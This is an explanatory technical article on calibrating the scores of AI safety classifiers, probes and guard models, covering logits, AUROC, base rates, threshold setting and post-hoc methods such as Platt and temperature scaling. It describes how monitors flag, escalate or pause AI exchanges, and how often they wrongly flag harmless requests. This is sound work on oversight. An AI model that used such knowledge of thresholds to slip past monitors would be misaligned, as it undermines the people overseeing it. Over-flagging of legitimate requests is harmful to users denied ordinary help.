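# Calibrating safety classifiers: from raw scores to probabilities, what AUROC measures, and how to set a threshold

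## What does a safety classifier produce, and how does it become a decision?

A safety classifier is a program that estimates whether a user's prompt to an AI model, the model's reply, or an action the model is about to take is harmful. The operator defines what counts as harmful in a written policy, which may cover weapons, cyberattacks or self-harm, for instance. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for having a classifier, which is that current methods of training a language model to refuse harmful requests are not robust enough on their own.

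A safety classifier outputs a number called a score. A higher score means that the input is more likely to be harmful. To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts, and decide what the action will be.

### From an exchange to an action

Take a student who asks a chatbot how attackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. The question is harmless, but it shares a good deal of vocabulary with harmful ones, and Kramár's team at Google DeepMind files questions of this sort under "hard negatives". Suppose a classifier computes the number 1.2 for this exchange. That is a raw logit. A logit is a score on the log-odds scale, where 0 stands for even chances and the values run without limit in both directions. "Raw" means that nobody has yet adjusted it against real outcomes. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range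 from 0 to 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid converts a logit of 1.2 to 0.77, 0 to 0.5, 3 to 0.95, and −9.2 to 0.0001. These outputs have the form of probabilities, but we can only find out empirically whether 77% of the exchanges that score 0.77 are harmful.

In the simplest arrangement, the system acts if σ(z) exceeds a threshold, which Kramár and colleagues write as τ, and otherwise lets the exchange through. With τ at 0.95, the student gets an answer. Because the sigmoid always rises with its input, a threshold of 0.95 on the probability is equivalent to a threshold of ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 on the logit. Engineers can therefore run a working filter on raw logits without knowing whether the probabilities are calibrated.

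A system can also use two thresholds. It allows everything at or below the lower one, flags everything at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a slower classifier that uses more compute. If the lower threshold is 0.3 and the upper 0.95, the student's question goes to the slower classifier, which is more likely to recognise that the question is about history. When Kramár's team deferred about 8% of cases this way, the error rate fell below that of either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

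Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a classifier that uses very little compute screens every exchange, and a more compute-intensive one checks only those that score above a first threshold. For those exchanges, the system averages the two classifiers' logits before the final decision. In a month-long run alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of exchanges (55,000 per million), and the system as a whole marked 0.05% (500 per million) for refusal. The first threshold can be loose because a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra computation, and the user still gets the answer.

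A classifier's flag can also lead to review by a person. OpenAI's 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models describes fast classifiers that pass suspicious content to a "safety reasoner", a language model that blocks high-risk replies. Accounts that cross set risk thresholds may receive deeper automated review and, in certain cases, manual review. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal monitoring that pages staff, who can then stop the work. Alarms outside the company lead to milder responses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a monitor may pause a task and ask the user to review the next action, while in the API the task stops. OpenAI acknowledges that this will sometimes happen to legitimate work.

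### Three common kinds of classifier

Different kinds of classifier can produce the raw logit. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model already computes as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, then adds the products and a constant to get the logit. This adds very little computation. Cunningham's team puts a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for one pass through a separate model with four billion parameters. An exchange has many tokens, so a probe produces many logits, and the designer must choose how to combine them into one score. Kramár's simplest probe takes the mean. Anthropic's probe keeps a running average so that one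 odd token does not trigger the classifier.

A guard model is a language model that a developer has trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are well-known families, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares a new guard model with ten members of them. The typical guard model answers with a verdict token. Before it produces that token it assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary, and Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, show how to get a probability out of this: keep only the logits of the verdict words and rescale them so that they sum to one. With two words,

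p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe)) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe)

The guard model's raw logit is the logit of the "unsafe" token minus the logit of the "safe" token. If these are 6.0 and 3.5, the difference is 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92 for "unsafe".

The remaining option is to give a general language model the policy or a set of instructions in its prompt and ask for a ruling. The boundary with guard models is blurry. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two models trained specifically to reason from whatever policy the operator supplies. The operator can then change the policy by editing a document. However, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that its own internal reasoner of this type is so slow that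 smaller classifiers have to select the content it reviews. As Kramár's team uses it, a prompted model also returns only a yes or a no, without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust.

### Counting errors when harm is rare

Any of these classifiers can miss harmful inputs or flag harmless ones. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall or detection rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The two rates at a given threshold are its operating point.

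Both rates depend on the inputs used to measure them. Kramár's team prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It caught about 91% of short attack requests. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless security questions like the student's. A single FPR for "harmless traffic" therefore averages over people whose requests are wrongly flagged at very different rates.

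An operator can't tell from either rate how many alarms are real, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are harmful. In ordinary traffic, the base rate is tiny. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages, one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts. The company warns that these figures are rough, but only their order of magnitude matters here.

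Suppose a classifier with a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 1% screens a million exchanges at a base rate of one in 10,000. That TPR is realistic, since OpenAI reports end-to-end recall for GPT-5.6 of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on deliberately difficult test cases.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 83 | 9,999 | 10,082 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 989,901 | 989,918 |
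| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. Here it is 83 out of 10,082, or 0.8%, which means about 120 false alarms for each harmful input caught. If the system blocks everything it flags, it blocks about 10,000 harmless exchanges to stop 83 harmful ones. If it only escalates flagged inputs for a second check, that many checks may be manageable. The same classifier, with the same true and false positive rates, would have a precision of 98.8% on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless.

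OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the flags are wrong. The classifier in the table is right 99.0% of the time, while a program that never flags anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

### Odds, evidence and calibration

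The arithmetic is easier in odds. If p is a probability, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the sigmoid run backwards. A likelihood ratio measures the evidence in a score: how many times more probable that score is among harmful inputs than among harmless ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, then becomes an addition:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio

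The prior is the probability one would assign to harm before seeing the score, which is the base rate. In the table the prior odds are 100 to 999,900, so the prior log-odds are −9.21. A flag is 83 times as probable for a harmful exchange as for a harmless one (83% against 1%), and ln 83 is 4.42. Adding this to the prior log-odds gives −4.79, and the sigmoid of −4.79 is 0.008, the same 0.8% as before. A factor of 83 is strong evidence by most standards, but the prior is so low that reaching even odds would take a factor of 9,999.

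The likelihood ratio of 83 is an average over everything above the threshold. Each score has its own ratio, and in a good classifier the ratio for a very high score is much larger than for a score just above the threshold. This is a reason to keep the score after the decision, for example to put the highest-scoring cases first in a reviewer's queue.

A set of scores is calibrated if, among the inputs given probability p, a fraction p are harmful. Of 1,000 exchanges scored at 0.9, about 900 should be harmful. Liu and colleagues define calibration for the model's confidence in whichever label it picks, safe or unsafe, but for decisions about blocking, the useful version is the one for the harmful label. Researchers commonly measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which they compute by sorting scores into bins and averaging the gap between stated probability and observed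 frequency. Over the million exchanges in the table, calibrated probabilities must add up to about 100, because 100 of the exchanges are harmful. If the sigmoid outputs add up to 40,000, they are not calibrated for this traffic, even if each one looks plausible.

### Moving the threshold

With the threshold at the top of the scale, the system flags nothing, so TPR and FPR are both 0%. As the threshold is lowered, both rates rise or stay the same, until at the bottom the system flags everything and both are 100%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR at each threshold.

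Seven exchanges are enough to draw an ROC curve. Suppose three harmful exchanges score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.75 catches two of the three harmful exchanges and flags no harmless ones. Lowering it to 0.5 catches no more harmful exchanges but flags one of the four harmless ones, a false positive rate (FPR) of 25%. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three harmful exchanges at the same FPR. The area under the curve, AUROC, equals the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, which is true here for 11 of the 12 possible pairs.

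Ranking, calibration and the choice of threshold are separate properties of such a system. Ranking is the order of the scores, and the ROC curve depends only on that order. Halving every probability in the example leaves the order and the curve unchanged but destroys any calibration. Conversely, a program that gives every exchange a probability of 0.0001 is calibrated on the traffic in the table but cannot tell a harmful exchange from a harmless one.

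The threshold depends on how the operator weighs false alarms against missed attacks. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár's team instead minimised a weighted sum of error rates in which wrongly flagging ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as missing attacks. The two rules could well give different thresholds for the same scores. A threshold of 0.5 might flag almost nothing in traffic like the table's, even if the scores were well ranked and calibrated, because few exchanges would contain enough evidence to score that high.

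## Why is a raw logit not yet a probability?

A sigmoid output is not guaranteed to be a real probability, although training pushes it towards one. Developers usually train classifiers by minimising cross-entropy, which equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The average loss is smallest when the outputs equal the true probabilities. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) notes that this guarantee holds only at the exact minimum and with infinite data. Real classifiers learn from finite data with one mix of inputs and then work on another. Operators also sometimes read a different number from the one that training optimised.

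### The base rate of the training set

Developers often train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because a random sample of traffic would contain almost no harmful ones. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared 38 ways of reading harmfulness from the activations of 15 language models, using curated training sets with 100, 500 or 2,000 examples of each class. A classifier that learns perfectly from such a set outputs probabilities that are correct only if half of all requests are harmful.

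Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges gives an exchange a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. Because the prior odds in training were even, the likelihood ratio is also 9. In traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.09%. About one in 1,000 exchanges with this score is therefore harmful, rather than the 900 in 1,000 expected if the score were the probability.

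On the logit scale this error is a constant, 9.21, and an operator who knows the base rate can subtract it without changing the ranking. This correction works only if the examples within each class have the same distribution in training and in traffic. If the harmless half of the training set is mostly recipes and homework, the likelihood ratio for a question about the Equifax breach is also wrong, and subtracting a constant can't fix it.

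### Logits that grow without better ranking

If a linear probe separates its training examples perfectly, with every harmful one above zero and every harmless one below, then multiplying its weights and constant by ten lowers the training loss without changing the ranking. A logit of 2 becomes 20, and a logit of −1 becomes −10.

| Logit | Probability of harm | Loss if harmful | Loss if harmless |
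|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.007 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | 20.000 |

No training example lies on the wrong side, so the large losses in the last column never occur during training and nothing limits how large the logits grow. Those losses do occur on new exchanges. If 88 of every 100 new exchanges with the same logit are harmful, their average loss is 0.37 when that logit is 2 and 2.4 when it is 20.

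*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) can separate the training classes perfectly, no finite set of weights minimises the loss. As training proceeds, the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and their direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. For the training examples nearest the boundary, training for ten times as many steps adds about ln 10, or 2.3, to the size of the logit. The size of a logit therefore depends partly on when the engineer stopped training, as well as on the exchange being scored.

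Probes are especially prone to this. A language model's activations contain thousands of numbers per token, and a probe that reads more numbers than it has training examples can separate almost any labelling of them. In experiments by Mishra and colleagues, activation-based monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out prompts from familiar sources, but a linear probe with 2,000 training examples per class had an AUROC of 0.81 on reworded prompts. The classes did overlap, but barely in the familiar data. The team penalised large weights in its linear probe, which makes the best weights finite, but the strength of the penalty then partly determines how large the logits are.

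### Overconfident networks, and then underconfident ones

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues raised this as a general concern about deep learning. Researchers had found in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo's team tested much larger networks on images and documents. A 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, because its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

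Guo's team explains that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting the loss, so its probabilities got worse even as it picked more correct labels. When the team divided all the logits by a single number fitted on held-out images, the ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%, which shows that most of the miscalibration came from the scale of the logits. The team also linked miscalibration to deeper and wider networks and to weaker regularisation, but did not claim to have shown that these cause it.

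Later work showed that accuracy and overconfidence don't always rise together. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models and found that some of the newest and most accurate families, including the Vision Transformer, were also among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that a still newer generation was underconfident on familiar images. One of these newer networks, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than the Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). These are all image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about any particular guard model or probe. But they make it hard to defend applying a rule of thumb such as "neural networks are overconfident, so shrink the scores" without first measuring the direction of the error.

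### The probability of a word

A guard model's score compares the logits of two verdict words, so it is a probability about the next word, and it depends on the rest of the prompt as well as the exchange. Liu and colleagues list several pairs in use, including "safe" and "unsafe", "harmful" and "unharmful", and "yes" and "no". These words appear in very different contexts in a language model's training data, so an exchange need not get the same score under each pair.

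A model's bias towards one word distorts its scores the way a wrong base rate does. Suppose the wording of the instructions raises the "unsafe" logit by 1 for every input. The odds rise by a factor of 2.7, so for the same exchanges, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.23 and a score of 0.50 becomes 0.73. Liu's team attributes part of the miscalibration it found to this reliance on single tokens. For three of the four guard models whose scores the team plotted, most confidences lay between 90% and 100%.

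Fine-tuning on labelled exchanges should weaken such habits, since it pushes the model towards the correct verdict word. But the model then learns how often annotators chose "unsafe" in that dataset, under that dataset's policy. The frequency will be different for an operator who has a stricter policy or whose traffic contains fewer harmful exchanges.

Rescaling the probabilities of the two words so that they sum to one can also hide the fact that the model gave most of its probability to other words. A model that gives 2% to "unsafe", 1% to "safe" and 97% to other words gets a score of 0.67, the same as a model that gives 67% to "unsafe" and 33% to "safe". This may be a minor problem in practice. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that ended with an unfinished answer field, and the permitted labels then typically took nearly all the probability.

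### Verdicts that follow written reasoning

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Chegini's team at Apple fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to classify safety and ran it with and without this reasoning. With reasoning, most scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. Without it, the scores were more moderate, often between 0.3 and 0.7.

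The researchers also interrupted the reasoning after each token and read off the verdict probability. In one example, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless prompt rose from 9% to 99%. The average over many false alarms rose similarly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a false alarm is by definition a case that ended above 50%. The comparison of the two sets of scores does not have this problem.

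A plausible mechanism is simple. Once the model has written that a request is dangerous, "unsafe" is almost the only word that can sensibly follow. The score is then the probability of the verdict given the exchange x and one particular chain of reasoning r. The model's overall leaning is an average over all the chains that it might have written:

P(unsafe | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(unsafe | x, r)

If six of ten sampled chains end at 0.99 and four end at 0.01, the average is 0.60, yet any single run looks nearly certain. Sampling ten chains takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one, and the average only measures how consistently the model reaches a verdict. A model can be consistently wrong. Chegini's team found that the crowding of scores near 0 and 1 also reduces how much harm a classifier catches at very low false-positive rates.

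### Maxima and similarities

If the score for a whole exchange is the highest of a probe's token logits, its meaning depends on the length of the exchange. Suppose each token of a harmless exchange has a 0.1% chance of scoring above 0.9, independently of the others. The maximum then exceeds 0.9 in 9.5% of harmless exchanges with 100 tokens and in 63% of those with 1,000. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real percentage rises more slowly with length.

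Taking the maximum over categories causes a related problem. In NVIDIA's *GCP Text Moderation Integration*, the simpler of two set-ups takes the highest score from Google's text moderation service and treats anything above 0.80 as a violation. Even if each category score is perfectly calibrated, the highest can be lower than the probability that the text violates at least one category. If three categories each score 0.4, the maximum is 0.4, but the probability of at least one violation could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and is 0.78 if they are independent. Google's list also includes topics such as health, finance and law. If the maximum runs over all of them, a text that correctly scores above 0.80 for law counts as a violation.

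Other scores have no built-in link to probability. Latent Guard, a monitor that Mishra and colleagues re-implemented, uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. At each layer, it takes the similarity of a prompt's activations to the average harmful prompt and subtracts their similarity to the average harmless one. It then averages the results over the layers, which gives a score between −2 and 2, and flags any prompt that scores zero or higher. A prompt that scores zero is equally similar to both averages, but it doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of being harmful. Applying a sigmoid would not turn the score into a probability, because the output could never fall below about 0.12, even for a clearly harmless prompt.

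### What providers tell their customers

OpenAI used to warn developers that its moderation scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities," according to documentation that a user copied into the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI announced a new model with calibrated scores that "more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation. It said on its developer forum, in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, that this should let developers keep their thresholds when later models arrive.

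One developer replied to that post with scores for the same text from before and after the switch to the new scale. The harassment score rose from 0.46 to 0.89, and the graphic violence score fell from 0.46 to 0.18. One text isn't enough to tell which scores are better, but a threshold of 0.4 on graphic violence would have flagged this text before the switch and not after.

OpenAI is more cautious in its current guide than in its 2024 announcements. It describes each score as the model's "confidence", advises developers not to treat scores as automatic blocking decisions, and warns that policies built on them may need recalibration as the underlying model changes. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists one accuracy figure per category, the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.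 Like AUROC, that figure depends only on the order of the scores, and the document gives no calibration figure. A customer who uses a score of 0.8 as a probability is relying on OpenAI's stated intention that scores can be read that way, and would do well to check them against labelled traffic.

Google Cloud's *Moderate text* says its confidence scores reflect likelihood, but it calls them "only predictions" and tells customers not to depend on them for reliability or accuracy. It also distinguishes likelihood from severity. "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", which describes worse violence. Even a calibrated probability of harm would therefore not measure how severe the harm is. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, Google computes a separate severity score for its Gemini models, and the API's default blocking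 method uses both probability and severity.

### When calibration is unnecessary

An operator with one classifier can ignore most of this. To flag 0.1% of harmless traffic, the operator can sort the scores of a large harmless sample and set the threshold at the value that 0.1% of them exceed. Cunningham's team did much the same with WildChat. The scale of the logits doesn't affect which exchanges the system flags.

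Meeting an accuracy target does not require calibration either. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes finding the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers are accurate enough on nine tenths of a set of labelled answers, then testing that threshold on the remaining tenth.

Engineers can compare classifiers without calibrating them if they only want to know which ranks better. Mishra and colleagues object to judging each monitor at its own threshold, since any monitor can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the language model refused, then counted the harmful prompts it caught. Latent Guard caught 23%, fewer than the 32% that the model refused without a monitor. Rescaling Latent Guard's scores would not have changed that result, because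 the problem was how it ranked the prompts.

A threshold on raw logits works for one classifier with one action, on traffic that stays the same. An engineer can search labelled data for the threshold with the lowest weighted error, as Kramár's team did, without knowing the probability p that an exchange is harmful. But the engineer has to repeat the search whenever the weights change, and a system that can warn, pause or block needs different weights for each action. With calibrated scores, the engineer can calculate each threshold directly from the weights. For example, if missing a harmful exchange is as bad as 999 false alarms, blocking is the better choice when 999p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above 0.001.

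*NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for AI agents that use tools, has two risk thresholds that depend on its scores having this kind of meaning. Recalibration cut the ECE of those scores from 0.085 to 0.013. However, the test set had only 128 examples, an average of about 8.5 for each of the 15 bins in its calibration plot, so changing one label could move a bin's observed rate by more than ten percentage points. The improvement is plausible, but the test set is too small to support a figure as precise as 0.013.

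A shared threshold also needs scores that mean the same thing for all text. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, gave German text higher scores than text in other languages. On average, a moderator using one threshold would have acted on four times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

The same problem arises when we average logits from several classifiers. Suppose one classifier gives a logit of 3 and another gives −0.5. The average is 1.25, so the combined verdict is harmful. If the second classifier's logits were ten times too large, it would give −5 instead, and the average would be −1. The verdict would flip, even though each classifier would still rank exchanges in the same order.

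A human review team that can read 200 cases a day needs only raw scores to pick the 200 highest-scoring cases. It needs probabilities to predict how many of those cases will be harmful. A system that compares a person's confidence with a model's to decide whose answer to use also needs probabilities.

Calibration alone does not make that comparison useful. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected human and AI judgements on 3,957 safety-related questions. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI model 65.3%, but choosing the right source for every question would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they used the test results to choose the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage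 points below the better of the two sources. The models' stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough (AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.68), and calibration cannot fix that.

A bare threshold is hardest to use when the base rate changes. Suppose a wave of attacks raises the harmful share of traffic from one in 10,000 to one in 100 for the classifier in the earlier table, which has a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 1%. If the inputs within each class stay the same, so do both rates, but precision rises from 0.8% to 46%, and blocking every flagged exchange might become reasonable. If the scores are calibrated log-odds, the operator can add the change in prior log-odds, 4.6, to each score and apply the same cost rule as before. This correction is not valid for a cosine similarity or an inflated logit, because neither is a calibrated log-odds.

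## How is a raw score turned into a probability?

To turn raw scores into probabilities, an engineer runs the classifier on exchanges with known labels and fits a function that maps each score to the share of exchanges near that score that were harmful. This doesn't change the classifier's weights, so it works even for a classifier that somebody else runs, as long as it returns scores. Researchers call the procedure post-hoc calibration and the labelled exchanges the calibration set. The methods differ mainly in how flexible the function is. A more flexible function can correct more kinds of error but needs more labelled data.

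### Why the calibration set must be separate

The classifier must not have trained on the exchanges in the calibration set. The earlier probe, for example, separates its training examples perfectly. If 88% of new exchanges with a logit of 2 are harmful, as we supposed before, its output is already right for them. But every training example with that logit is harmful, so an engineer who fitted the function on the training examples would conclude that a logit of 2 means near certainty, and would stretch the logits until they were badly overconfident.

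A reworded copy of a training prompt can cause the same problem, so splitting the data by source or conversation is safer than splitting it at random. If labelled examples are too scarce to set any aside, the engineer can use cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the examples, scoring the remaining fifth, and repeating until every example has a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. The engineer then trains the final classifier on all the examples, so its scores may be on a slightly different scale from the ones used for calibration.

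### Platt scaling

John Platt proposed his method in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose scores have no built-in link to probability. It multiplies the score z by a slope a and adds a shift b:

p = σ(az + b)

The engineer chooses a and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the calibration set,

−Σ [tᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

where tᵢ is the target for exchange i. The obvious targets are 1 for harmful exchanges and 0 for harmless ones. But if the scores happen to separate the calibration set perfectly, those targets push the slope towards infinity, just as they do in training. Platt therefore moved the targets slightly inwards. With N₊ harmful and N₋ harmless exchanges, they are

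t₊ = (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) and t₋ = 1 / (N₋ + 2)

With 20 harmful and 2,000 harmless exchanges, the targets are 0.955 for harmful exchanges (t₊) and 0.0005 for harmless ones. With only two harmful exchanges, t₊ is 0.75, because two examples are weak evidence that a high score always means harm.

Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, proved that this loss is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. They also found that Platt's published pseudocode didn't always reach the minimum, and they supplied an algorithm that does. (They write the formula as 1/(1 + exp(Af + B)), so their A is negative when higher scores mean more harm.)

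Their formula for the gradient also shows what the fit achieves. At the minimum,

Σ (tᵢ − pᵢ) = 0 and Σ zᵢ(tᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

The first equation, from the shift, makes the average probability equal the average target, which is very close to the share of the calibration set that is harmful. The second, from the slope, removes any linear trend between the errors and the score.

Platt scaling is exactly right if the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Suppose harmless exchanges have an average logit of 0, harmful ones have an average of 3, and the standard deviation is 2 in both classes. The log likelihood ratio for a logit z is then 0.75z − 1.125. The student's question about the Equifax breach had a raw logit of 1.2, which the sigmoid alone converts to 0.77. Its log likelihood ratio is −0.225, so a logit of 1.2 is a little more common among harmless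 exchanges than harmful ones. On a calibration set that is half harmful, Platt scaling would give the question a probability of 0.44.

If the spreads differ, the log likelihood ratio is a parabola, so no straight line fits it. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), which compares calibration methods on nearly 2,000 dataset-model combinations, includes a version with an added z² term for this case.

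They also compare Platt scaling on logits with Platt scaling on probabilities, the input used by the popular software library scikit-learn. Platt scaling did worse on probabilities, and on one large group of datasets it made the forecasts worse than leaving them uncalibrated. One likely reason is that probabilities near 0 or 1 are squeezed together. For example, 0.99 and 0.9999 differ by less than 0.01, but their logits are 4.6 and 9.2. When harm is rare, most of the evidence is in differences like this, so a safety team should fit the function on logits.

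### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling keeps the slope and drops the shift:

p = σ(z/T)

The engineer chooses the temperature T that minimises the loss on the calibration set. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. For example, dividing a logit of 6 by a temperature of 4 gives 1.5, which lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.82. A temperature below 1 moves probabilities away from 0.5.

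Temperature scaling leaves a logit of zero at zero, so it can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. It therefore can't correct a wrong base rate. If a score of 0.99 should be 0.01, temperature scaling can only lower it to just above 0.5.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves a general form of this limit. If a model's stated confidence is always above one half but its accuracy is below one half, its ECE after temperature scaling is at least one half minus its accuracy. Shen asked small language models multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. One model was right 22.4% of the time on one test, so the minimum ECE after temperature scaling was 0.276. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.283, and Platt scaling, whose added shift lets it go below that minimum, reduced it to 0.060.

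Moderation models show a milder version of the same thing. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six general-purpose language models judge about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and fitted one temperature per model. The temperatures ran from 2.7 to 9.0, so every model was overconfident, and scaling cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama 3.1 8B, which had flagged 85% of the harmless items, had the largest remaining error. This would be expected if much of the error was a shift towards "flag", although Hu did not test Platt scaling to confirm it. Scaling changed no verdicts because it never moves a score across the 0.5 threshold.

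Temperature scaling is popular largely because of tasks with many classes, where more flexible methods can overfit. Guo and colleagues also tried a version with a full matrix of weights, which has about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes. It overfitted the calibration set and left their 110-layer network with an ECE of 25.5%, worse than with no calibration. A safety classifier usually has two classes, so temperature scaling has only one parameter fewer than Platt scaling, the shift. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) concludes that leaving out the shift is typically unnecessary, after finding that a switch from Platt to temperature scaling could raise the ECE by as much as 0.19. There seems to be little reason to prefer temperature scaling for a safety classifier with labels from both classes.

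### Beta calibration

Some classifiers are overconfident only at one end of the scale. Beta calibration takes a score s between 0 and 1 and gives each end its own slope:

p = σ(a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c)

The parameter a controls the result when s is near 0, because the second term is close to zero there, and b controls it when s is near 1, where the first term is close to zero. If a and b are equal, the formula reduces to Platt scaling on the logit of s. The method is named after the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. It assumes that the scores in each class follow a beta distribution rather than a normal distribution.

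With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, beta calibration leaves a score of 0.01 at 0.01 but lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.91. Platt scaling could match both values, but it would then give a score of 0.5 a probability of 0.24, while beta calibration gives it 0.41. Finding out which is right requires labelled exchanges with scores in the middle of the range.

The engineer fits the three parameters by minimising the same loss as before, keeping a and b at zero or above so that the function never falls as the score rises. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 break the formula because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Software can easily produce these scores by rounding very confident ones.

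### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

The methods so far assume a particular shape for the curve. Histogram binning assumes almost nothing. The engineer divides the scores into bins and gives every new exchange the share of harmful exchanges in its bin:

p = (harmful exchanges in the bin) / (all exchanges in the bin)

The bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of exchanges. Equal-width bins can end up with few exchanges or none. For an empty bin, the software that Berta's team wrote uses the share of harmful exchanges in the whole calibration set, so a very high score that falls in an empty bin would get an average probability. Bins with equal numbers of exchanges avoid this, but their estimates can still be noisy. If 5 of the 100 exchanges in a bin are harmful, the estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

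Noise can also put the bins in the wrong order. Take eight labelled exchanges, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1

Dividing the eight exchanges into four bins of two gives probabilities of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, from the lowest scores to the highest. The two exchanges with the highest scores get a lower probability than the two below them, which makes little sense if higher scores mean more harm.

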